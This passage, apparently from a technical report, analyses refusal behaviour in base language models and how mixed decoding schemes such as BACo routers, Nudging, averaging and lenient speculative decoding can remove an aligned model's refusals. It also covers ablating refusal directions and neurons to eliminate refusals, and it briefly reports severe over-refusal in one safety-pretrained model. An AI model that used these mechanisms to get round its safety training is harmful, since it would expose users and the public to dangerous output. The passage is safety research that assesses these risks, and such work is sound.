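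Llama's refusal rate and harmful-response rate on HarmBench add up to almost 104%, so at least about 4% of its responses counted as both refusals and harmful responses. Yu and colleagues looked for refusals only in the first 150 characters, and a base model can decline and then give the harmful answer. The classifier may also have misjudged some responses.

### The refusal direction in base models

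Chat models have an internal feature that is closely linked to refusal. Researchers find it by averaging a model's hidden states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracting:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is the refusal direction. To remove it from a hidden state $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

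where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

This direction already exists in base models. In four pairs of base and chat models, researchers compared the direction from the chat model with the base model's hidden states. As in the chat model, the base model's states aligned with the direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to reuse a feature the model learned in pretraining.

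A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so the comparison doesn't show that base models use the direction to refuse. Changing the hidden states is a better test. Removing the direction from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models nearly eliminated their refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made both models refuse over 88% of harmful requests.

Yu and colleagues instead searched for a small set of neurons that would produce refusals by itself, and without which the rest of the network would comply. The sets they found contained less than 1% of each model's parameters. Switching off this set in Llama-3-8B reduced its refusals on HarmBench from 55.4% to zero and raised its harmful-response rate from 48.4% to 91.2%. Switching off an equal number of random neurons left that rate almost unchanged from the original, at 49.1%.

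The evidence is weaker for Qwen. Removing the selected neurons raised its harmful-response rate from 32.7% to 88.7%, but removing random neurons also raised it, to 64.2%. Much of the increase may therefore come from general damage to the model. Repeated searches on the same model found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, so no single group of neurons is responsible for refusal.

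### LLaMA 1 and the doubt about newer base models

Text from ChatGPT in the training data can't fully explain these refusals by base models. ChatGPT's answers spread across the web after November 2022, and later training data probably contains many of its refusals. But LLaMA 1, whose web data was collected before then, still refused about half of the harmful requests.

LLaMA 1 refused differently from the two newer base models. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When researchers added the refusal direction from LLaMA 1's own hidden states, the model often said it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" were common online long before chatbots, often from people who didn't know the answer. Removing the direction stopped refusals in the two newer base models but not in LLaMA 1.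 This could mean that chat training changed LLaMA 1 more deeply, or only that an older, less capable model produces less coherent text.

Critics of the 2024 test doubted that the newer models were base models in the usual sense. Qwen2's developers have said that its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. The critics suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which might also make refusals more likely. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused only 13% of harmful requests.

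A base model is trained only to predict text, but that text can include thousands of conversations in which an assistant refuses. Olmo 3 is a clear example, since its developers have published its training data. Wang and colleagues found 1,800 documents in that data containing paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The data they searched covered both general pretraining and mid-training, a later stage that uses more selected and synthetic text.

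### One word, two harmful-response rates

Wang and colleagues used the base version of Olmo-3-7B to test how much its refusals depend on the opening of its reply. They took 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest. The harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), sound dangerous. The prompt was plain text that labelled the user's request and the assistant's reply. For each opening, the model wrote eight responses to every request, and a classifier called WildGuard judged separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

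Two of the openings, called A and B here, contain the same word and differ only in punctuation and whitespace. Wang and colleagues had already selected B for its effect on mathematics.

| Opening supplied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| Agreement to help | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
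| Opening A | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| Opening B | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The apology prevented nearly all harmful responses, but it also made the model refuse most harmless requests. Opening B was almost as safe without this side effect. It brought the base model closer to the behaviour of Olmo's post-trained versions, which refuse more selectively.

More refusals explain only part of the difference between A and B. If we assume that refusals are never harmful, then

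$$\text{harmful-response rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{harmful share of the other responses}$$

With A, 61.7% of responses did not refuse, and 69% of those were harmful, so about 43% of all responses were harmful. With B, 18.1% did not refuse, and 1% of those were harmful. If B had changed only the refusal rate, about 12% of all responses would still have been harmful.

After opening B, the model usually began by discussing what the user was asking, and its responses averaged about 600 tokens. After opening A, it often answered immediately, and its responses averaged about 140 tokens. Fewer than 6% of the responses to harmful requests reached the length limit, so B's low rate is not mainly due to responses being cut off before they became harmful.

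The model sometimes refused even with a supplied opening. For one request about mass violence, it refused in all eight responses without an opening and in five of eight when the opening was A. The 42.4% may overstate the danger, because WildGuard's harmful label includes responses that only start to comply or merely repeat the request. When the opening was a question word, the model often repeated the request as a question, and WildGuard labelled 89% of the non-refusals harmful.

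Olmo would also rarely open with A or B. Wang and colleagues ranked its most likely openings over 100 harmful requests from another dataset. Agreement to help was in the top three and an apology came sixth, but neither A nor B made the top 20, so the researchers added them by hand. The difference between A and B shows how sensitive the model is to small changes, but the 27.3% better reflects what happens when it writes alone.

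B helped in Olmo, but it made refusals of harmful requests less common in the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The apology and the agreement had similar effects in Olmo and the Qwen models. A developer therefore can't assume that an opening that is safe in one base model will be safe in another.

### The link to training documents

A possible explanation is that each opening resembles the start of a certain kind of training document, and the model continues as that kind of document would. To look for this link, Wang and colleagues recorded hidden states from about 13,000 of Olmo's training documents, including 1,186 with refusals. For each hidden state they took from the model's responses, they found the ten most similar document states and counted how many came from each kind of document.

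The apology moved the model's hidden states towards documents with refusals. A and B both moved them towards written reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, but B had a much stronger effect. At the end of the opening, all of B's nearest matches came from written reasoning, compared with a quarter of A's. Later in the response, 11% to 16% of B's matches did, compared with about 4% of A's. This is consistent with the longer, more deliberate responses after B.

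Similar hidden states don't prove that those documents caused the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested the cause directly for mathematics by editing the data. They took a word that often begins worked solutions, replaced it with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training text, and trained the model on the result. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the test problems. A model trained on the unedited text solved 2.4% with the same opening.

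An arbitrary word can therefore gain a strong effect from the documents it appears in. The experiment was not repeated with refusals, so the explanation for A and B is likely but unproven.

The effect also depended on where the original word was inserted. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy in mathematics from 38% to around 70%. Inserting it in the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. If the same holds for safety, a base model's first few words could matter more than similar words later.

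### Making base models safer in pretraining

If base models learn how to respond to harmful requests from their training documents, developers could change the documents. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite harmful passages with context and warnings. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests and educational texts about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a special warning token at random places in unsafe text.

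Base models were tested on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished texts for them to complete. The standard base model produced harmful completions in 44% of cases and the safety-pretrained one in 11%.

Simply removing harmful text from the training data did not help. Maini and colleagues gave models trained on different data the same safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals, and then compared them. These figures therefore describe how well safety lasts, not how the base models behave.

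| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning token lowered the rate to about 8%. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did worst because its training data contained no harmful material, so it hadn't learned how to respond to such material.

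Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason why filtering falls short in *Beyond Safe Data*. They built an artificial medical world in which some drugs have dangerous effects, and removed every text that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it. After safety training, the model still named such drugs in 30.6% of cases when a single word or marker was supplied at the start of its response. It had inferred which drugs cause the harmful effects from harmless statements about side effects. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly stopped this, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from about 73% to 54%.

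Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every 100 words of training text. An unsafe verdict is followed by an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there. In a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, this reduced harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9% on the test Maini and colleagues created. The two methods' results are hard to compare because the ordinary base model in the earlier study started at 44%. The lower starting rate here may be because the model was trained only on filtered educational web pages.

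Needless refusals are the main drawback to watch for. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. Li and colleagues found a larger problem in SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released. It gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for a model with safety reflections. On a test of following explicit instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1%, while the other two scored 27.4% and 28.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to severe over-refusal. The three models also differed in their training after pretraining, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

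The benefit of including safety reflections in pretraining can also disappear after post-training. When Li and colleagues pretrained a model with reflections and then gave it ordinary post-training without them, it complied with 65.5% of harmful requests after a harmful opening, about the same as a model that had never seen reflections (64.2%). With reflections in both stages, the model complied with 7.5%. Base drafting uses the base model before post-training, so it could benefit from safer pretraining even if the aligned model has lost the effect.

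However, safety reflections might not work well with a router. If a base model flagged its own text as unsafe and began to end the response, BACo could make it continue, because BACo ends a response only if ending it is also the aligned model's top choice. Nobody has tested this combination.

### Consequences for base drafting

A developer can't assume that the base model in a mixed system will comply with a harmful request, or that it will refuse. Llama-3-8B, one of the base models that BACo used, refused about half of the harmful requests in Yu and colleagues' tests. A base model such as Pythia would probably refuse less often. Safety-pretrained models should be less likely to start a harmful answer, but one that refuses too often would reduce the variety that base drafting is meant to provide.

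The prompt layout can change the result as much as the choice of model. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain layout and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though in many of those refusals it only claimed that it couldn't understand or help. Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the chat version's exact format. BACo gives its base model a plain layout, so the relevant figure is how often that model refuses in a plain layout, after whatever the aligned model has already written.

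Those first words could lead the base model toward either refusal or compliance. If the aligned model starts with a full refusal phrase, a base model will usually continue it. A single neutral token constrains the continuation much less, and Olmo's response to A and B suggests that even a line break could affect what follows. The punctuation rule in BACo-P-Punc was meant to improve the writing, but it might also keep the base model from making some of the small choices that affect safety.

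## How base-written tokens can remove a refusal

In BACo, the aligned model may write only one token before the base model takes over. Under the published routing rules, a response to a harmful request could then lose its refusal. The trace below is inferred from those rules and uses invented probabilities, because there appears to be no published test of BACo on harmful requests.

### One harmful request under BACo

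Suppose a user sends a request that the aligned model would almost always refuse with "I can't help with that". The aligned model samples "I" as the first token. The response is not yet a refusal, since "I" also begins "I think", "I would start by" and many other sentences.

"I" is a complete word, so the router now chooses which model writes the next one. BACo-P makes this choice using only the base model's confidence. The base model receives the request in a plain layout, followed by "I", and many verbs could come next. If its most probable token has a probability of 0.25 and the routing threshold γ is 0.5, the base model writes the deciding word, even if the aligned model puts 97% of its probability on continuing the refusal.

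The base model would do less damage at this point if it gave a complying word a high probability. If it gave "would" a probability of 0.6, for example, the router would have the aligned model choose the word instead, and the aligned model would probably refuse. Under BACo-P, the base model can remove a refusal only where its most likely token has a low probability.

For a given request and first token, such as "I", the base model's top probability for the next token doesn't change between samples, so this routing step always picks the same model to write the second word. The risk would therefore fall mainly on certain requests.

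Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, commonly break contractions such as "can't" into "can" and "'t". Wang and colleagues intend each word to come from a single model, but an implementation has to detect that "can" is unfinished. If it treats "can" as a complete word, the router chooses a model again, and the base model could turn the start of "I can't" into "I can help".

The response may also continue after a finished refusal. BACo blocks an ending that isn't the aligned model's top choice, but it doesn't force the response to end when that model would stop. After "I can't help with that.", the next token would start a new sentence, where a base model is often uncertain. BACo-P might then let the base model choose that token, and the base model could keep writing. This is probably a smaller risk than losing the refusal phrase, since Qi and colleagues found that base models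 rarely gave a harmful answer after a long refusal phrase.

### What the other routing rules would protect

The punctuation rule in BACo-P-Punc wouldn't protect the second word, because "cannot" is neither punctuation nor formatting. The rule could help a few words later, after "I cannot help with that". The aligned model's top token there is probably a full stop, so the aligned model would write it and end the sentence. Without the rule, the base model might continue with "but here is".

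The function-word rule would protect some refusals. Function words include pronouns and auxiliary verbs, so a part-of-speech tagger should count "cannot" as a function word. BACo-FC would then have the aligned model write "cannot", but it would let the base model write content words such as "apologize" and "unable". The table shows how both rules apply to common refusals.

| Refusal the aligned model would write | Deciding word | Does the punctuation rule protect it? | Does the function-word rule protect it? |
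|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | "cannot" | No | Yes |
| "I apologize" | "apologize" | No | No |
| "I'm sorry" | "sorry" | No | No |
| "I am unable" | "unable" | No | No |

How well the function-word rule protects refusals would depend on how the aligned model words them. The aligned Gemma model that Qi and colleagues tested began nearly all its refusals with "I am unable", so the base model could replace "unable" with "happy". Llama-2-7B-Chat began its refusals with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the rule would protect only "I cannot".

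BACo-P-FC applies the function-word rule first and then the probability rule. But under a different definition in an appendix to the paper, the base model also writes whenever its own sampled token is a function word. The base model could then follow "I" with "can" or "will", and the protection would disappear.

Wang and colleagues also defined a router, BACo-P-A, that lets the base model write only when the aligned model's top probability is below a threshold, γ. If the aligned model gave "cannot" a probability of 0.97, it would write the word at any γ up to 0.97. But a model that is certain to refuse can still divide its probability between different wordings. If it gave "cannot" 0.50 and "can't" 0.47, the base model would write the next word at a γ of 0.6. The researchers found this router less effective at improving the trade-off between diversity and quality, because the aligned model's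 confidence was a less distinctive signal.

Another router, BACo-PR, would be particularly bad for refusals. It divides the base model's top probability by the aligned model's:

$$m_t = \text{base} \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\max_y P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c_t)}{\max_y P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid c_t)} < \gamma$$

If the base model's top probability is 0.25 and the aligned model's is 0.97, the ratio is about 0.26, so the base model writes the token at any threshold above that. If the aligned model were also unsure, with a top probability of 0.30, the ratio would be 0.83 and the base model would write only at high thresholds. For the same base model uncertainty, this rule is therefore most likely to override the aligned model when the aligned model is most certain, as it often is at the start of a refusal. BACo-HR makes a similar comparison using entropy and has the same problem.

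BACo-Judge instead uses another aligned model to judge whether the next word could reasonably vary. The base model's continuation must also be acceptable, which the paper describes as reasonable and meaningful. The published prompt contains examples about stories, a die roll and the capital of France, but no instruction about safety. The judge model might still reject a harmful continuation without one.

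### The same request under other schemes

Under Nudging, the aligned model would write the second word, because the base model is uncertain after "I". Nudging also keeps the aligned model's whole draft of up to 16 tokens if the draft ends the response, so the aligned model could write a short refusal such as "I can't help with that." in one turn. Long refusals, such as those from Llama-2-7B-Chat, would depend partly on the base model continuing them.

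Nudging is vulnerable when the base model gives a high probability to a word that begins a compliant response. If the base model gave "Step" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, it would write that word itself, and the response would begin like a set of instructions.

Under plain averaging, if the aligned model has a 0.97 chance of continuing the refusal and the base model has a 0.05 chance, the combined chance is

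$$\frac{0.97 + 0.05}{2} = 0.51$$

The response would therefore depart from the refusal about half the time at this word alone.

Conformative decoding would keep the refusal in this case if the aligned model put the whole 0.97 on one word, because that exceeds the cutoff of 0.95 and the scheme would exclude every other word. The refusal would be much less secure if the aligned model were slightly less confident, giving "cannot" 0.90 and "can" 0.06, while the base model gave them 0.05 and 0.80. Both words would pass the cutoff, and with equal weights "cannot" would have a probability of only 0.49.

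The table compares the schemes for the original example, in which the base model's most likely token has a probability of 0.25 and its chance of continuing the refusal is 0.05. The aligned model gives a single refusal word a probability of 0.97. All the schemes use ordinary sampling.

| Scheme | Chance that the second word continues the refusal |
|---|---|
| BACo-P, γ = 0.5 | 5% |
| Plain averaging | 51% |
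| Nudging, γ = 0.4 | 97% |
| Conformative decoding | 100% |

Switch Generation and Weak-to-Strong Decoding would usually avoid the problem at this word. In Switch Generation, the aligned model writes the first 50 tokens by default. In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a small aligned model drafts the beginning, and the large base model takes over only once it is confident about continuing the draft, so a base model that is uncertain after "I" would not write the second word.

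### A rough estimate of the harm

Let $q$ be the probability that a response starts with a refusal phrase. If $h_{\text{refusal}}$ is the harmful-response rate after such an opening and $h_{\text{other}}$ the rate after any other opening, the overall rate is

$$H = q\,h_{\text{refusal}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{other}}$$

Qi and colleagues' results for the Llama-2-7B base model provide example values. Its harmful-response rate was 16.4% after "I cannot", 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot" and 68.6% with no supplied opening. If 90% of responses start with "I cannot", then

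$$H = 0.9 \times 16.4\% + 0.1 \times 68.6\% \approx 21.6\%$$

With the longer phrase, the result is about 8.8%. The table shows how both estimates change with $q$.

| Share of responses that start with a refusal phrase | Phrase is "I cannot" | Phrase is "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.9% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 35.4% |

The source of the harm differs between the two phrases. When 90% of responses start with "I cannot", those responses account for 14.8 of the 21.6 percentage points, because the base model often continues with a harmful answer after only two words of refusal. With the longer phrase, 6.9 of the 8.8 points come from responses that start differently.

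These estimates assume that the base model writes everything after the opening, but in BACo the aligned model also writes part of it. Suppose instead that the aligned model wrote the whole remainder and never gave a harmful response after a refusal phrase. If it gave harmful responses after 42.1% of other openings, the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat after five tokens of a harmful answer, $H$ would be about 4.2% with $q$ at 0.9. Even this could be too high, since a base model's own opening may commit the response to much less than the start of a harmful answer does.

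Two other simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The 68.6% comes from responses in which the base model wrote its own opening, and some of those openings were probably refusals. The rate should be somewhat higher after openings that are not refusals. The formula also treats $q$ as the same for every request. If the refusal phrase disappears mainly on requests that the base model tends to answer, the overall rate will be higher than the formula's estimate.

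The largest gap is that nobody appears to have measured $q$ for BACo. Its value will depend on the pair of models, the router and the threshold. The other figures come from a small model released in 2023, so the calculation shows how the risk depends on the opening but doesn't predict the rate for any current system.

### Asking for several answers

People use diversity methods to get several answers to one request, and Wang and colleagues sampled ten per prompt in most of their tests. If each answer has the same independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful is

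$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each answer has a 5% risk of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is $1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. With a 1% risk per answer, the chance is almost 10%.

The 40% figure assumes that every request carries the same risk. If 5% of requests always got a harmful answer and the rest never did, the average risk per answer would still be 5%, but ten answers to the same request would be no more likely than one to include a harmful response. If half the requests carried a 10% risk and the other half none, ten answers would include a harmful one about 33% of the time.

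BACo-P always makes the same routing choice for a given request and first token, so its risk probably varies considerably between requests. The 40% is therefore better read as an upper limit for an average risk of 5% than as a typical value. It gives little reassurance about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can look for requests that work and keep sampling from them.

### Safety scores for Nudging

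Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on the safety part of just-eval-instruct, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues assembled from several sets of instructions. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions) to 5 (doesn't go along with the malicious intent). For Llama-2, the base model had 70 billion parameters and the aligned model that supplied words had 7 billion. For Gemma-2, the base model had 27 billion and the aligned model had 2 billion.

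| Model family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Both, with Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 3.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-2 | 1.97 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Nudging made both base models almost as safe as their aligned versions. An average score of 4.95 means there were very few serious failures. At most 1.25% of responses could have received the lowest score.

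The aligned model achieved this while writing a small share of the text. Across all of just-eval-instruct, it supplied 15.7% of the tokens with Llama-2 and 5.5% with Gemma-2. The share may have differed on the safety questions, especially where the aligned model wrote a short refusal in full. The result still fits the finding that a base model usually continues a refusal once the response contains a clear refusal phrase.

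The test has some limits. A score of 5 covers both refusing and steering the user towards something harmless, so it doesn't measure refusals separately. The prompt also began by describing the model as a helpful assistant, which can make a base model refuse more often. The published scores leave out OLMo because its small aligned model scored lower on safety than the larger base model, and nudging can pass on an aligned model's safety only if that model is safe to begin with.

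The scores are also indirect evidence of a problem with BACo-P. In this test, Fei and colleagues had the aligned model write wherever the base model's top probability was below 0.4. The aligned model's words at those positions were enough to bring the safety scores close to the maximum. With the same threshold, BACo-P would have the base model write at positions of this kind, except for the first token.

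The comparison is inexact because Nudging used a small aligned model with a much larger base model, while BACo's main experiments used two models of the same size. Fei and colleagues also used greedy decoding, and the first token that BACo reserves for the aligned model may provide some of the same protection. Still, the result suggests that much of the aligned model's effect on safety comes from positions where BACo-P would let the base model write.

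*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* supports the idea that uncertain positions matter for safety. Its method inserts tokens where a model's entropy is high, using signals from a reward model to choose them. This improved results on tests of safety, helpfulness and reasoning. The paper's experiments didn't test what happens when a base model writes the tokens at those positions instead.

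### What the tests of BACo covered

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on open-ended instructions, everyday chat requests and story writing. They also tested it on mathematics, explicit instructions, multi-turn conversations and repetition between answers. Their paper reports no harmful-response rate or refusal rate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of BACo's developers, has a chapter on the system. The thesis's contents pages list the same main experiments and no section on safety or refusals.

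Wang and colleagues have the aligned model write the first token because early tokens strongly influence the rest of the response and the two models tend to disagree there. This improved quality and made degenerate answers less likely. Safety was not the main purpose, so any protection for refusals would be a side effect.

When comparing BACo with other approaches, the paper warns that training a model for diversity changes the model's output distribution and can compromise safety. BACo avoids that damage because it leaves both models' weights unchanged, but it also changes the distribution that users' answers come from.

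In their impact statement, Wang and colleagues say that most methods that promote diversity risk amplifying harmful output, and they call BACo complementary to safety alignment. Their advice to add standard content filters is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the aligned model's own protection remains before a filter checks the response.

Little evidence exists about safety under plain averaging, either. Fei and colleagues compared it with Nudging on 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, none of which tested refusals. Wang and colleagues tested averaging only for diversity and quality. The 0.51 in the earlier example is a calculated figure, and no experiment has confirmed that real refusals fall by that much.

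### Why the risk may be smaller

The aligned model can still refuse after the base model writes one word. Suppose the base model follows "I" with "would". If the aligned model writes the next word, it can choose "not", and the response may become a refusal again. With BACo-P-Punc, switches between the two models were most frequent near the start, so the aligned model would often write again before the text made a refusal unlikely.

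Those later turns may be less useful for refusing than the aligned model's usual first turn. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals were hard to trigger in the middle of a harmful response, even though the model's hidden states still showed that the text was harmful. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing. Attention components, which bring in information from earlier tokens, help the model recognise harm, and later components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) help produce the refusal. A model can continue to recognise harm while delaying the refusal, and in BACo the base model could write more of the answer during that delay.

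The base model may also refuse by itself. If it complies less often, the second term of the harm estimate is smaller. With Llama-2-7B's 68.6% rate, the 10% of responses without a refusal phrase contributed 6.9 percentage points. They would contribute 4.8 points with Llama-3-8B's 48.4% rate on HarmBench, and less than one point with Qwen-2.5-7B's 7.5% rate on AdvBench. The first term would change as well, but Qi and colleagues measured the effect of refusal phrases only in Llama-2 and Gemma.

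A base model can also write the word that the aligned model would have chosen, as in the opening phrase of BACo's answers about reputed jobs. It could likewise continue a refusal with "cannot" if the request and the first token make that the natural next word. But many words could follow "I" after a harmful request, whereas the reputed-job request leaves little choice in how to begin an answer.

The intended use of BACo also limits the danger. Wang and colleagues designed it for open-ended writing and advise against using it for high-stakes or safety-critical work. Most requests for a poem or a holiday idea don't call for a refusal. A service could use BACo only for such requests, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them, since a request for a story can also ask for harmful instructions.

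A general chat service has less control over what people ask. Wang and colleagues suggest giving users a slider to choose between diversity and quality. With BACo-P, moving it towards diversity would raise the threshold γ and let the base model write more of the response. Unless the service fixed γ for harmful requests, a user could weaken the aligned model's influence by moving the slider.

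## Drafts that the aligned model checks before accepting

In BACo, the aligned model cannot reject a word the base model has written. In speculative decoding, a common method for speeding up text generation, it can. The exact form of this method produces each response with the same probability as the aligned model alone, whichever model writes the drafts. A base model could therefore draft every token without making refusals any less likely.

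### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. Reading the model's weights from memory takes up much of each run, so evaluating several tokens in one run takes little longer than evaluating one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to save time. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, for example five. The large model, called the target model, then computes its own probabilities at all five positions in a single run, and the system checks the tokens from left to right. When the system rejects a token, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft, which depended on the rejected token. If all five pass, the target model supplies a sixth.

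With this method, an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarization model ran 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) presents the same acceptance rule, developed independently. In checked base drafting, the base model would be the draft model and the aligned model would be the target model.

### Why the check is exact

Let $q(x)$ be the probability the draft model gives to token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability the target model gives it. The draft model samples a token from $q$, and the system accepts it with probability

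$$a(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A token that the target model rates at least as probable as the draft model does always passes. If the draft model gives a token 0.4 and the target model gives it 0.1, it passes a quarter of the time. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_v \max(0,\, p(v)-q(v))}$$

which contains only tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

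The proof is short. The draft model proposes $x$ and the system accepts it with probability $q(x)\,a(x) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. The total probability of a rejection is what remains after adding this up over all tokens:

$$1 - \sum_v \min(p(v), q(v)) = \sum_v \max(0,\, p(v)-q(v))$$

This equals the denominator of $r(x)$, so the two cancel, and replacements add $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$ to the probability of $x$. In total,

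$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\, p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

The same holds at every position, so each whole response also keeps the probability the target model gives it. The proof holds for any $q$, so a bad draft model, even one that picks tokens at random, slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of the output.

The result also holds for temperature and nucleus sampling, as long as $p$ is the distribution after those adjustments. Under greedy decoding, $p$ puts all its probability on one token, so a draft token passes only if it is the target model's top choice.

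Speculative decoding guarantees only that the output follows the target distribution, so the output is only as safe as that target. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to speed up BACo without changing its routing. A system that did this faithfully would reproduce BACo's mixed output, and any refusals lost because of the router would still be lost.

### A refusal under the exact check

In the earlier example, the aligned model continued a refusal with a probability of 0.97 and the base model with 0.05. Treating the next word as a choice between refusing and complying gives these figures:

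| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, $p$ | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Base model, $q$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Redrawn after a rejection | 0.92 | 0 |
| Output | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The base model proposes complying 95% of the time, but the aligned model accepts only 3.2% of those proposals ($0.03/0.95$). It rejects the rest, which make up 92% of all cases, and the replacement is always a refusal because refusing is the only option the base model proposes less often than the aligned model would. The final response is a refusal 97% of the time, compared with 5% under BACo-P.

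The remaining 3% is the aligned model's own failure rate, which the check doesn't lower. The check also doesn't make the aligned model better at recovering from a harmful opening, but the model has to continue such openings only as often as when it writes alone.

### A test with an unsafe draft model

A proof about an algorithm doesn't guarantee that software implements it correctly, and computers introduce rounding errors. The *speculative decoding* guide for vLLM, a widely used program that runs language models, describes the method as lossless only up to the hardware's numerical precision.

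*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a draft model's poor safety could carry over into the checked output. The three target models were Llama 3.2 3B and the 3B and 1.5B versions of Qwen 2.5, each with a smaller draft model from the same family. The 953 prompts included harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, and questions about bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. A first round produced 16,783 samples and a follow-up produced 48,072, all with greedy decoding.

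In the most direct test, Kadadekar retrained the Llama draft model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it learned to prefer harmful answers. On its own, the retrained model refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93%. When it drafted for the unchanged 3B model, all 4,006 responses were byte-for-byte identical to those written with the original draft model. The system refused 79% of the AdvBench requests with either draft model, the same rate as the 3B model alone.

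In the first round, 267 responses (about 9%) differed from what the target model wrote by itself, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Ten of them received a different safety classification. Changing the number format used in the calculations altered far more of the text than changing the draft model did, leaving only 36% to 53% of responses identical, but no safety score changed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

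The algorithm should give exactly this result under greedy decoding, and Kadadekar presents the study as a check on real software. The study is smaller than its 48,072 samples make it look. Half of them repeat the same tests with different random seeds, which had no effect. Another 4,006 come from a 70B model that was never run alone for comparison. The unsafe draft model was tried with only one target model. A single comparison could also miss a difference smaller than about seven percentage points.

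The study didn't cover sampling at higher temperatures, where a draft token can be accepted without being the target model's top choice. It also didn't cover other serving software or methods that draft several alternative continuations at once. The unsafe draft model was a retrained chat model rather than a base model, but the proof applies to both.

### Relaxing the check

Exact checking rejects many tokens that would have done no harm, so developers often loosen it to gain speed. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version they call lenience, which multiplies $q$ by a number $\ell$ between 0 and 1 before the comparison:

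$$a_\ell(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{\ell\, q(x)}\right)$$

No token can then appear with a probability above $p(x)/\ell$. In translation tests, setting $\ell$ to 0.1 raised the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times.

With $\ell = 0.2$, the system in the refusal example accepts 15.8% of the proposals to comply. This raises the chance that it complies from 3% to 15%, so the chance of a refusal falls from 97% to 85%.

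The cap is most useful where the aligned model is nearly certain. With $\ell = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.0001 can't rise above 0.0005, but a token with a probability of 0.2 can rise to 1, so the cap gives no protection there. Increases also multiply across an opening. The earlier five-token opening, where each token has a probability of 0.1 under the aligned model, would go from one in 100,000 samples to about 3% of them if the base model gave each token at least 0.5.

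*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distributions of several other relaxed rules. One produces a weighted average of $p$ and $q$, the same result as plain averaging. Another accepts any draft token from an allowed set, such as all tokens at least a tenth as probable as the target model's top choice. Within that set, the output follows the draft model's preferences. A third uses a trained judge to decide which tokens to keep when the exact check would reject them. Applied to the refusal example, the rules give very different results:

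| Rule | Chance that the next word continues the refusal |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 97% |
| Lenience, $\ell = 0.2$ | 85% |
| Equal average of $p$ and $q$ | 51% |
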